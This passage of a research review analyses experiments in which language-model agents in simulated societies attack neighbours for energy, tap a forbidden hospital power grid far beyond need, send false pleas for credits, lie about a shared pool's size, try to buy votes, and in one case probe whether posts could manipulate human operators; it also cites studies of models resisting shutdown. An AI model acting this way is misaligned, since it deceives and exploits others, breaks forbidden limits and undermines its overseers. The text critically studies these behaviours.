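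The researchers tested this by removing the modules for emotion, ethics and identity. Agents still specialised, but their average authority fell by 70 percent with two of the models and by 39 percent with the third. Much of their authority therefore depended on these modules. The comparison between models is less convincing because the paper gives identical figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on several measures, which is unlikely for separate experiments and may be a mistake. The role of family is also uncertain. One analysis found that, among agents with equal skills, authority went mainly to those with both a clan and a strong social identity, but another found no significant effect of this kind with the same model.

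Ji and colleagues found no reliable link between an agent's authority and the benefits it had accumulated, whether or not their analysis took proposals into account. They also observed that the agents who carried most of the burden of coordination often lacked lasting authority.

The sharing rule may be the reason. An agent's share of each product depended on its preferences, not its rank, so a leader couldn't use its position to take more. It could still have tried to steer the others into making what it wanted most. Letting the most influential agent set the shares would be a much harder test, because that agent could then give itself more.

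## Hoarding and violence among language-model agents under scarcity

Agents gained no extra goods from rank in Ji and colleagues' simulated societies. Other researchers have built worlds where agents can run out of food or energy, or where one agent can take as much as it likes from a shared supply.

Scarcity makes power seeking harder to recognise. An agent that kills a neighbour for food may have taken no more than it needed to stay alive. An agent that keeps taking more when its store is full is a better example of power seeking, even if it never attacks anyone. To tell the two apart, we have to know how much the agent needed, which is easy to work out in some of these worlds and impossible in others.

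### Two agents and no food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. In this version, language models control the agents, and the grid is 30 by 30 cells. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. An agent gains 50 units by stepping onto a food source. It can also give energy to others nearby, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack a neighbour, killing it and taking its energy. The prompt lists these rules but doesn't tell agents to survive or pursue any other goal.

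In the harshest trials, two agents start side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stands still lasts about 20 steps. Killing the other immediately would let it last roughly 20 more, but under the rules, food might still not have arrived by then. The researchers also ran a version with one extra sentence in the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

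| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack, game version | Trials with a gift of energy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
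| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

(The last column is for the version without the game sentence.)

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages, such as 83.3 and 16.7, without the number of trials, which was almost certainly six. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations are also consistent with six trials. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.333 gifts with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is the result if one of six trials had two gifts and the rest had none. No set of twelve trials could produce both figures.

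With so few trials, the rates are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4o's attack rate runs from 36 percent to over 99 percent, and in the game version it runs from under 1 percent to 64 percent. If the extra sentence had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would still appear about 8 percent of the time. No attacks in six trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 46 percent. The differences between models are harder to explain by chance, since GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials and five other models never attacked in a combined thirty trials.

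The paper also claims that aggression appears only in larger models, but in its own results this holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although each was tested alongside a smaller related model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the standard version.

None of these attacks was hoarding, because the attackers were close to death and gained only a little time.

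### Whether it is a survival instinct

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have a genuine survival instinct. If so, the models that killed to stay alive should also refuse to walk to their deaths, which another of their experiments can test. Agents had 20 steps to collect a treasure to the north, and in one version they had to cross a poison zone that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them.

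GPT-4o behaved as the theory predicts, going for the treasure in every trial when the path was safe but in only a third of them when it was poisoned. Other models did not fit the theory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of the earlier trials, crossed the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never attacked and usually gave energy away, crossed it in only a third of trials. An agent could also refuse to cross without having a survival instinct, if it expects to die before it reaches the treasure. Staying alive is then a means to finishing the task, as it was for Omohundro's chess robot.

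Attacks by well-fed agents would be better evidence of power seeking. The researchers also ran a world with food and up to 60 agents for 1,000 steps. GPT-4o agents in that world shared often and occasionally killed, but the researchers don't report how much energy the killers had. Agents using GPT-4.1 mini mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. One agent with 343 units of energy, enough to stand still for over 300 steps, could see ten food sources and wrote that it was prioritising "systematic energy accumulation", but then stayed where it was. As far as it could tell, nobody nearby was short of food, and it may have been saving energy to reproduce.

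These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer studies use different designs instead of repeating the trials. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a Sugarscape with 100 agents that must trade because they need both sugar and spice. They can cheat by breaking a promised exchange. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses 1,000 scenarios in which a model faces a threat such as shutdown, and reports that most models considered or took risky steps to preserve themselves.

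### Taking power that nobody needed

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) built a simulated world in which each agent's need is easy to calculate. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses 1 unit of power per turn. They can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery. They can also take 10 units at a time from a power grid, but the agents are told in the prompt that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it is forbidden.

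In the scarce version, each agent needs another 2.5 units of power to last until the end, and the battery holds enough for all four. In the other two versions, agents start with enough power to survive without taking any more.

Some models took far more than they needed. In the most plentiful version, four agents using Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid an average of 19.7 times per run, which gave them about 197 units. The group already had the 52 units it would use over 13 turns. Under scarcity, they tapped the grid an average of 31.3 times, although one tap each would have more than covered the shortage, and sharing the battery equally would have covered it without any taps. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid in any version. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the eleven models.

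Scarcity therefore made some models behave worse, but need explains very little of what Qwen 2.5 72B took. This is clearer evidence of excess than anything in the Sugarscape trials, and it harmed people outside the game. It is weaker evidence that the agents wanted power over anyone. An agent could use extra electricity only to keep running or to donate, and agents almost never donated. The models are also old and may have planned badly. Agents typically emptied the battery within two turns, and even among the models that didn't draw from the grid, only about half the agents survived a shortage that equal sharing would have solved.

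*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a study of simulated commerce, found a milder link between scarcity and bad conduct. When an agent's stock was among the lowest quarter in its run, the odds that it sent a misaligned message were 1.58 times as high. When different AI judges labelled the messages, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Agents short of stock may have misstated things to get supplies, or may have checked their facts less carefully.

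### When thinking costs energy

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a world in which the scarce resource is the energy that agents spend on thinking. Five small open models take part for 30 rounds. An agent pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, at a cost of

C = 0.015 · T · √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. Writing 10,000 tokens costs a 4-billion-parameter model 300 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 450. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units for answering exam questions, depending on the difficulty, and split the reward if several get the same question right. An agent with no energy left shuts down until another agent donates some.

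Every agent's prompt makes staying active a priority. Agents also aim to maximise their own energy in the competitive version and the group's total energy in the cooperative version.

Under competition, the three smaller models stayed active throughout and gained between 1.13 and 1.42 units of energy for every unit they used. The two larger models shut down in every run, after an average of 14 and 5 rounds, and received no donations. By the end, Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smaller models, had gained enough energy to run for about twelve more rounds. This looks like hoarding, since it built up a large surplus while others had nothing, but it was doing exactly what the researchers had asked, and they had given it a goal with no upper limit.

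Under the cooperative goal, by contrast, Gemma spent 29 percent of its turns donating, and nearly all donations went to the two larger models. Those models stayed active longer, but Gemma now shut down in two of the five runs. The rescues also made little economic sense, because the larger models still spent more than twice what they earned. When the researchers charged every model the same price per token, no model shut down or donated under either goal. The agents seem to have given energy to revive each other rather than to even out their wealth.

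Halving the number of jobs made the agents compete for work but didn't cause a general collapse. The smaller models still lasted all 30 rounds. One of the larger models shut down sooner than before and the other later, with wide variation between runs.

Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times in all, and only under competition. That sabotage was so rare is mildly encouraging, but it used up the agent's turn and spoiled just one of twelve jobs. It also didn't directly help an agent raise its own energy, because a rival's loss didn't count as a gain. The researchers found more signs of selfishness in the advice agents gave each other before choosing jobs. Competing agents were more likely to send several others to the same job, where they would have to split the reward, while going elsewhere themselves. Poor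 coordination could also explain some of this.

### A lake with five fishers

The agents in the Energy Society could mostly earn a living without reducing what was left for later rounds. In a commons, taking more now can leave less for later, as the apple games with trained agents showed. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim to test whether language-model agents can share a commons.

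In its fishery, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

If the lake holds h tons of fish and the agents take x, the stock next month is 2(h − x), up to a limit of 100 tons. The stock doesn't shrink as long as x is no more than h/2, so the group can safely take half of the fish. From a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each, or 50 in total, and the remaining 50 grow back to 100. They can repeat this indefinitely.

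If each agent catches 12 tons a month, together they take 60 of the lake's 100 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. The second harvest leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons but can catch only the 40 that are left, which brings their total to 160 tons. At 10 tons each per month, they would catch 600 tons over a year.

A single greedy agent doesn't necessarily gain. Suppose one takes 14 tons a month while the other four stay at 10. The lake can't supply the fourth harvest, and the greedy agent ends up with at most 56 tons, instead of the 120 it would have got over a year at 10 tons a month. In this example, it gains only if the others make up for its larger catch. If they cut back to 9 tons each, the lake lasts, and over the year the greedy agent gets 168 tons while each of the others gets 108.

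The results are now mainly of historical interest because Piatti and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. They used the fishery and two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. Eight of the thirteen models in their main results never kept a resource going for 12 months. GPT-4o succeeded most often, in 53 percent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 percent and GPT-4 Turbo with 40 percent. Several models exhausted every resource in the first month.

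The researchers attribute most of these failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of a large harvest. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did, which fits this explanation. The researchers also added a newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents and instructed it to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted fell from 53 to 33 percent, and catches became more unequal. This shows how much damage one greedy agent can do, but it isn't evidence that agents become greedy without being told to.

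GovSim can't show whether agents take fish out of need or greed, because none of them has to eat. In its results, "survival" refers to the fish population.

### When the fishers have to eat

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added that missing need. Each of the five agents must have 7 units of fish every round, from its catch or savings, or it leaves the game permanently. The study tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

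In the plentiful version, the agents need 35 units a round and can safely take 50. Only 21 of 40 groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, even though the lake could feed everyone. Some agents may have overfished to build up savings, which is a sensible precaution for one agent but dangerous when several do it. When agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, 30 of 40 groups succeeded.

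In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can safely supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. Without laws, none of 40 groups avoided starvation, and with laws only one did. Agents could save the group by expelling a member. Across all versions, the preview shown to voters named an agent who would be expelled for about 17 percent of proposed laws, but only 1.6 percent of those laws passed. In the harshest version, 91 of 118 such proposals would have expelled two or more agents, though expelling one was enough as long as the lake was full.

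When groups started with a shared treasury of 100 units, agents made almost no attempts to expel anyone. Ten of 40 groups kept all five members alive by redistributing what they had. The drop in expulsion attempts suggests that agents had proposed expulsion mostly because they were short of fish, not to remove a rival.

The agents' reluctance to vote for expelling a member was not a firm principle. Rehm varied when the same expulsion law would take effect. It won 8 percent of votes when the preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of those voting on the delayed law mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote, so most understood what the law would do.

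These agents were much less willing to remove each other than GPT-4o was in the Sugarscape trials. They are newer, but they also needed a majority to remove anyone and had time to discuss alternatives, so we can't tell from this comparison whether newer models are less violent.

### Bosses and kings

In SovSim, one agent has more power than the rest from the start. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a shared pool of $120. What they leave doubles each round, up to $120 again, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. A run lasts for up to 12 rounds. An agent that takes z dollars, when the group leaves R dollars in the pool, earns

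payoff = z/3 + R/4

No agent needs money to stay in the game, and one that takes nothing still earns a quarter of what remains, so all taking is for profit. Each extra dollar an agent takes earns it about 33 cents but reduces its share of the remainder by 25 cents, for a net gain of about 8 cents. Each of the other three agents loses 25 cents.

Borah ran eleven models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, five times in each of four conditions.

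| Condition | Powers of the leading agent | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---:|
| Equals | None; all four choose at once and can take up to $30 | 52 of 55 |
| Boss | Chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but can take only $30 | 36 of 55 |
| King | Chooses last and can take everything that is left | 15 of 55 |
| King who reports the pool | As above, and first announces the pool's size, truthfully or not | 7 of 55 |

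With a king, the pool lasted in every run with GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash, but seven of the eleven models never kept it going to the end. The limit on taking made a large difference for GPT-5. As a boss, it took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, yet the pool always lasted. When it was king, the pool lasted less than four rounds on average.

Borah reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of the remaining pool that the leader took and how long the pool lasted. Some of this is arithmetic, because a leader who takes everything ends the game immediately. The leader also isn't always the cause of the pool's collapse. With o4-mini, the other three agents took about $27 each in the first round, which is already more than the whole group could safely take.

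Some kings took so much that they reduced their own total earnings. GPT-4o mini's king took about $73 of the roughly $76 left in the first round. It earned about $25 and destroyed the pool. If it had taken $15 a round and the others had carried on as before, it would have earned about $20 a round, or $240 in all. The same model answered every question correctly in a separate test on how much an agent could safely take, so it could apply the rule when asked. The prompt may have encouraged short-sightedness by giving a formula for the payoff "this month".

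GPT-4o's king planned further ahead, taking about $15 a round until the last, when it took about $75. Its written reasoning included the point that there were no future months left to protect. The extra $60 earned the king $5 and cost each of the others $15. The king didn't need the money, waited until taking it was safe, and had information about what would be left for the others. However, the payoff rule rewarded taking the extra money, and the less powerful agents also switched to maximising their own payoffs in the final round.

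GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly as before when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels such as "Agent D", so the agents playing kings were probably not just imitating kings from stories.

Across six models, kings who could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Kings in five of the models mostly understated the size, which could lead the others to take less. The prompt had pointed out that the announcement didn't have to be true, so the agents didn't come up with the idea of lying themselves. In these models, the power to lie did not significantly shorten the life of the pool, but it made the payoffs more unequal and gave the king a larger share of what the others left.

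## Emergence World: the same town run by different models

Unlike the kings in Borah's experiment, who got their power from the rules, the residents of Emergence World all start with the same powers and can gain more only by earning credits, winning votes, begging or stealing. Emergence AI, a company that builds autonomous AI systems for businesses, ran five copies of this town in 2026, each with ten residents and lasting 15 days. In four copies, a single model controlled all ten residents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, Gemini and Grok controlled three residents each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini two each.

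Akkil and colleagues kept the roles, rules, tools and starting resources the same in all five towns. They mostly chose cheap, fast models rather than each company's best, because running ten agents for two weeks is expensive. Newer versions have since replaced all four models.

### Energy, credits and votes

Residents need credits to recharge their energy, and they die if it runs out. Every few days, residents describe their recent achievements at the Victory Arch and vote on who deserves a grant, so their income depends on what their neighbours think of them. Residents can also give each other credits or steal them.

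A town hall proposal passes if 70 percent of residents, or seven of the ten, support it. Proposals can amend the constitution, redistribute credits, add tools, and create or delete agents. An agent that could reliably get seven votes would therefore control the town.

Akkil and colleagues write that every agent received rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the prompts and tool descriptions they published forbid only theft, violence and arson. The five articles of the original constitution don't mention lying or hoarding either. In their results, they class deception among acts that break no explicit rule. The towns differed most on crimes that the published prompts did forbid.

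Some of the published text also encourages trouble. The intelligence specialist's role includes "take what you can", and the conflict mediator's lists physical confrontations among its methods. The arson tool's description labels arson an extreme crime and includes the instruction to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This wording encourages a model to think of itself as a character in a story. All five towns used the same text, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may have increased crime in any town whose model was inclined to role-play. The blogger reamby similarly argues in *The World that deleted itself* that the widely reported results reflect the designers' assumptions as well as the models.

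### What happened in each town

The table shows one run per town. The crime figures come from the company's announcement of the study, in which Akkil and colleagues counted fewer crimes for GPT-5-mini than for any other model except Claude.

| Town | Residents alive at the end | Crimes | Share of votes in favour | Articles added to the constitution | Gini coefficient of credits |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
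| Claude | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 | 0.48 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 12 | 0.51 |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 55–85% | 0 | None left to measure |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | No votes | 0 | None left to measure |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | About 55% | 15 | 0.59 |

The Gemini town had by far the most crimes, but it also lasted almost four times as long as the Grok town, and both had about 46 crimes a day. Crime alone is unlikely to have killed the Grok residents, since nobody died in the Gemini town. Residents die only when they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them.

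In the Grok town, fighting began within hours, when Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, who immediately hit back. About an hour later, Flora, the resource strategist, threatened Anchor and stole Anchor's credits. By the end of the first day, five agents had committed violations, and retaliation continued for the rest of the run. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers attribute the crimes to the agents having had ample time to develop distinct personalities, but that can't be the whole explanation for this town, because the fighting began on the first day.

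The GPT-5-mini residents died because they didn't do what was needed to stay alive, even though their prompt stated in capital letters that they would die without energy. This doesn't fit the expectation that agents will protect themselves as a means to other goals. However, they may have been too weak as planners to act on the warning, in which case the result is weak evidence about more capable models.

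The Claude town was the most active in government. It passed twelve measures on the first day, including Flora's proposal to tax inactive agents. Flora's role text includes instructions to push for taxes and make doing nothing expensive, so the proposal followed them closely.

The 98 percent figure is the share of individual votes in favour, although Gizmodo misread it as the share of proposals that passed. Akkil and colleagues treat it as a sign that residents approved almost anything. The voting rules explain part of it, because the proposer counts as a supporter and a proposal passes automatically once six other residents vote for it. The Claude residents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal. Voting on most proposals therefore probably closed as soon as the sixth supporter voted, and the other three residents may never have had the chance to object.

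Residents made little use of the town hall to gain new abilities. They could write a tool and propose it for everyone's use, but only two such tools entered the registry across all five towns, and residents used them nine times in total. No town grew beyond ten residents. In the mixed town, the survivors approved a proposal for a new agent called Lux and wrote it a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. Agents that wanted power in general might have used these routes more, although getting a tool approved required a code review and seven votes.

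### No crimes and the most deception

The Claude residents never punched anyone, stole or started a fire, but they sent more messages that were verified as false than the residents of any other town. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits, would soon shut down and needed one credit, while the ledger showed it had unspent credits.

To find such cases, Akkil and colleagues had their classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, search all 70,489 actions in the five towns for possible deception. They then checked each flagged action against the records of payments, votes and other actions.

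| Town | Verified as deceptive | Not deceptive | Impossible to check | All messages flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 from declared experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |

The raw flags make the Claude and mixed towns look almost equally deceptive, but only 12 of the mixed town's 28 flags held up. The classifier treated some true accusations of theft and arson as fabrications, which penalised agents for reporting crimes. Some other flagged claims, such as an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger, couldn't be checked against the records. Technical failures also hid up to 200 actions from the classifier in each of the Claude and Grok towns, so it may have missed some deception.

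The 11 remaining flags in the Claude town came from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see whether others would believe them. Akkil and colleagues set these flags aside because the agents had declared the experiments. Agents in several roles are told to run social experiments, so they were partly following instructions, but they still misled the residents who believed the claims.

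Whether Claude was unusually dishonest is less clear. The same plea sent to five neighbours counts as five, and all 29 flags come from about six episodes. The Claude town also had ten residents alive for the whole run, so they had more days to beg and more neighbours to beg from. It had 1.2 verified false pleas a day, compared with about 1 a day in the Grok town before everyone there died.

The Claude agents may have committed no crimes because they closely followed the rules they could see. Stealing requires a tool labelled as criminal, but agents can beg with an ordinary message, and the published prompts don't forbid lying. An agent short of credits could get some by exaggerating its need without doing anything labelled a crime in its instructions. This is only a guess, but adding an explicit rule against false pleas and running the town again could test it.

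The ledger proves that these pleas were false, but not that the agents meant to mislead. An agent might have relied on an old memory of its balance, although the prompt gave its current balance at the start of each turn. A Grok agent named Mira told others that it was dying and needed one more credit when it had about 15, five times what residents start with, and it kept this up for too long for an outdated prompt to explain it. Mira could have recharged at any time, so its pleas come closer to gathering resources beyond need than most of the thefts do.

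The classifier flagged 29 messages in the Claude town, all from the last eight dates in the log and none from the first nine days. A test that stopped after a week would have found ten peaceful residents and no lies, which is the best argument for running a town this long.

### Votes for sale, but few sales

Agents in several towns also tried to buy political support. In the Grok town alone, agents made about 25 offers to trade credits or favours for votes, and 5 offers to pay someone to harm or pressure another agent. Akkil and colleagues could verify only two completed vote deals across all five towns, and no completed deals to harm or pressure an agent.

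Neither deal was clearly a vote purchase. In the Grok town, Flora and Genome voted for each other's proposals without exchanging credits. In the mixed town, one agent paid another for its vote, but the recipient publicly refused the deal and returned the credits. In other cases, the promised payment never arrived, or the target voted the other way.

No one could enforce these deals, so whoever acted first, by paying or by voting, had to trust the other to follow through. The residents also started with just three credits and needed them for energy, so many buyers may not have been able to afford what they offered. In the mixed town, Genome tried to send a credit, but the transfer failed because it didn't have enough. Two seconds later, it announced that it had sent the credit.

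The failed deals are still evidence that agents were willing to try to buy influence, but not that any agent gained control of the town hall this way. Counting offers alone would have greatly exaggerated how corrupt these towns were.

### Counting crimes in the mixed town

For the mixed town, heise's *Research simulation* reports more than 350 crimes, consistent with the 352 in the company's announcement. But the violations listed by agent in the later paper add up to 237. Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of these, or 91 percent.

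One possible reason for the gap is that the two counts treat intimidation differently. In the project's public repository, Akkil and colleagues include it with theft and arson in their measure of public order, while the paper defines crimes as successful punches, thefts and arson. However, the count of 237 includes at least one act of intimidation, so the difference isn't simply that one count includes intimidation and the other excludes it. The announcement may also have counted failed attempts, which the paper leaves out.

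The paper's arson figures are also inconsistent. The breakdown by agent lists 28 fires for Flora, while a description of the same run lists 56. Even if 56 is right, the difference would account for only 28 of the 115 missing crimes. The raw classifier produced a third total, 600, because it also counted failed attempts and agents' mentions of past crimes. Published counts for the Grok town vary too, with Moneywise reporting 204 crimes instead of 183. The crime totals are therefore best treated as approximate when comparing the towns.

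Two Gemini residents, Flora and Mira, committed most of the crimes in the mixed town, and this finding is more reliable than the crime totals. Even if other residents committed all 115 missing crimes, Flora and Mira would still be responsible for 61 percent. The third Gemini resident, Anchor, committed only three violations, although its role text suggests physical confrontation. About 7.8 percent of Flora's actions were violations, compared with 0.6 percent of Anchor's, so the choice of model can't be the only factor.

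Crimes in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The explanation in the announcement is that seven residents had died, which is simpler than Akkil and colleagues' suggestion that the residents may have developed some restraint.

### Did Claude learn to steal?

The study's most repeated claim is that Claude agents stayed peaceful when they lived only with each other but committed crimes when they lived with agents run by other models. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, a change in how an agent follows rules caused by the behaviour of the agents around it. In the announcement, they suggest that an agent that is otherwise safe may pick up harmful habits from its neighbours in order to keep up with them or stay alive.

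The evidence is three violations in 8,168 actions, a rate of 0.04 percent. The announcement refers to Claude agents in the plural, but there were two Claude residents, Lovely and the risk researcher Kade, and Kade committed all three violations. By the tenth day, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice.

Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At Kade's rate in the mixed town, we would expect about 1.3 violations in that many actions, and no violations about a quarter of the time. This calculation treats the three violations as independent, but they were all part of one dispute, so the evidence for a difference between the towns is even weaker.

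Kade also had different reasons to break the rules in the two towns. No one burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so we don't know whether a provoked Claude resident would have retaliated there too. Retaliation fits the broad definition of normative drift, but stealing from neighbours who had done nothing wrong would be stronger evidence that Kade had learned to treat theft as normal.

Claude's agents sent 18 verified false pleas in the Claude town and none in the mixed town. The 18 pleas came from at most six episodes among ten agents, so we would expect only about one episode from a pair of agents, and finding none is not surprising. The difference is therefore weak evidence that living with other models' agents made Claude's more honest, though one could use the same method to argue that it did.

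The change in Grok's behaviour was far larger and got less attention. Violations made up 4.6 percent of actions in the Grok town but 0.4 percent of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed town, where they committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. At the Grok town's rate, they would have committed about 105. Gemini's rate fell slightly, from 5.3 to 4.2 percent, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4 to 0.5 percent.

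Akkil and colleagues suggest that the Grok agents calmed down in the mixed town because most of their neighbours rarely broke the rules. This is plausible because feuds like the one in the Grok town need two agents who keep retaliating. However, Grok's roles changed along with its neighbours, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The 4.6 percent covers all ten residents of the Grok town, including Flora and Anchor, who were at the centre of its first fights. In the mixed town, Grok controlled only Blackbox, Genome and Anvil, while Gemini controlled Flora, Mira and Anchor.

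A fairer comparison would use only Blackbox, Genome and Anvil in both towns, or give each model every role in turn. Akkil and colleagues do compare one role, Kade, across models. Kade's violation rate was 3.6 percent under Grok in the Grok town and 0.07 percent under Claude in the mixed town. This suggests that the model has a large effect, but Kade's neighbours also differed between the two towns.

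### Inequality among ten residents and among three

Akkil and colleagues report that the mixed town was the most unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59, and the Claude town the most equal, with 0.48. They calculated these figures at the end of the run from the credits of the surviving residents. If one of n residents holds everything, the coefficient is

maximum Gini = (n − 1)/n

The highest possible Gini coefficient depends on the number of survivors. It is 0.90 for the ten in the Claude town and about 0.67 for the three in the mixed town, so the towns' coefficients of 0.48 and 0.59 are not directly comparable. The Claude town reached 53 percent of its maximum and the mixed town 88 percent. For three agents to have a coefficient of 0.59, the richest must hold roughly 90 percent of their combined credits.

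Another way to make the towns comparable is to count all ten original residents and assume that the seven dead ones hold nothing. The mixed town's coefficient then becomes

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.59 = 0.88

This is almost the maximum for ten agents. The mixed town was therefore much more unequal than it appears from the original figures, although part of that inequality comes directly from the deaths.

The Claude town wasn't especially equal either. If five residents had shared all the credits equally and the other five had nothing, its coefficient would have been 0.50. These figures don't show that anyone in either town was hoarding, because the coefficient doesn't measure how many credits the richest agent had. If a town had only ten credits in total, an agent with 90 percent of them would have a modest reserve, given that it has to keep paying to stay alive. Residents of the mixed town also gave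 the most, transferring an average of 4.44 credits per agent per day, compared with 0.81 in the Claude town.

### The agent that voted for its own removal

After its relationships and the town's government had broken down, an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote to have itself removed. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Verdict repeats the company's description of the event as the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to end its own existence.

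We would expect the opposite from an agent that tries to stay alive whatever its goals. But this is a single case, and Mira's prompt gave it a personality, close relationships and a diary. A model continuing a tragic story could well have written the same entry. Mira also tested whether its billboard posts could manipulate the human operators, which sounds more worrying. However, its role was to run experiments on behaviour and influence others, and it seems to have extended this to the people watching.

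### The case for testing whole populations

Companies usually test a model alone, on short tasks, before releasing it. Akkil and colleagues argue that agents that will run for weeks alongside other companies' agents also need long tests in realistic mixtures of models. They want developers to judge the safety of the whole system, including its tools and other agents.

The results give this proposal some support. The Claude town's false pleas took more than a week to appear, and Grok's much lower violation rate in the mixed town suggests that a model's behaviour among its own copies may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Kade's three violations add little support. Akkil and colleagues also hope that developers could predict how a town will turn out from its first week, because the crime totals had already diverged by then. That may work for violence, but it would have missed the Claude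 town's deception.

They also recommend that the software itself block harmful actions, since an agent under pressure may ignore a written rule. The town's software already did this in a limited way by letting agents vote only at the town hall, whatever they wrote in their reasoning. Its designers deliberately left theft and arson possible to see whether agents would commit them. A company running agents in its own systems would rarely have a reason to allow either.

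Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that its general behaviour stayed the same, but they give figures for only one run of each. They therefore don't claim to have ranked the models, although Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, presents Claude as the safest. The study didn't vary the number of residents, their roles or the length of the run. Even with thousands of recorded actions, each town is one observation, because the residents react to each other and an early fight can affect everything that follows.

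A second season began on 29 June 2026, with the same roles and ten residents per town. In JDN's interview *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), the company's head describes adding Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral to the four original model families and subjecting the towns to unexpected shocks. The repository also lists stronger models for the new season, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. There don't seem to be any published results yet. Changing the models and adding shocks at the same time will make it hard to tell which caused any difference from the first season, unless the company also runs the new models without the shocks.

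## Collusion and exploitation in simulated markets

The vote buyers in Emergence World could not enforce a bargain. Sellers in a market often can, because they can punish a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices. They can therefore keep prices high together without agreeing to, and several research groups have tested whether AI agents do this.

### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell similar drinks and set their prices every morning. If they compete hard, each earns $20 a day. If both charge what a single owner of the two shops would charge, each earns $40. A shop that undercuts the other's high price earns $50 that day, but the other shop charges the competitive price from then on, so each earns $20 a day.

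Undercutting thus gains a shop $10 once and costs it $20 on every later day. If the shop counts each day's profit as δ times as valuable as the previous day's, keeping the price high pays as long as

40/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 20δ/(1 − δ)

This works out to δ ≥ 1/3, so even a fairly impatient shop should keep charging the high price. The threat works only if the shops keep competing and can see each other's prices. It also fails if both know when the last day is. Nobody can punish a price cut made on that day, so both will cut, which removes the reason to keep prices high the day before, and so on back to the first day.

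Economists call this tacit collusion. Calvano and co-authors measure it with a profit index:

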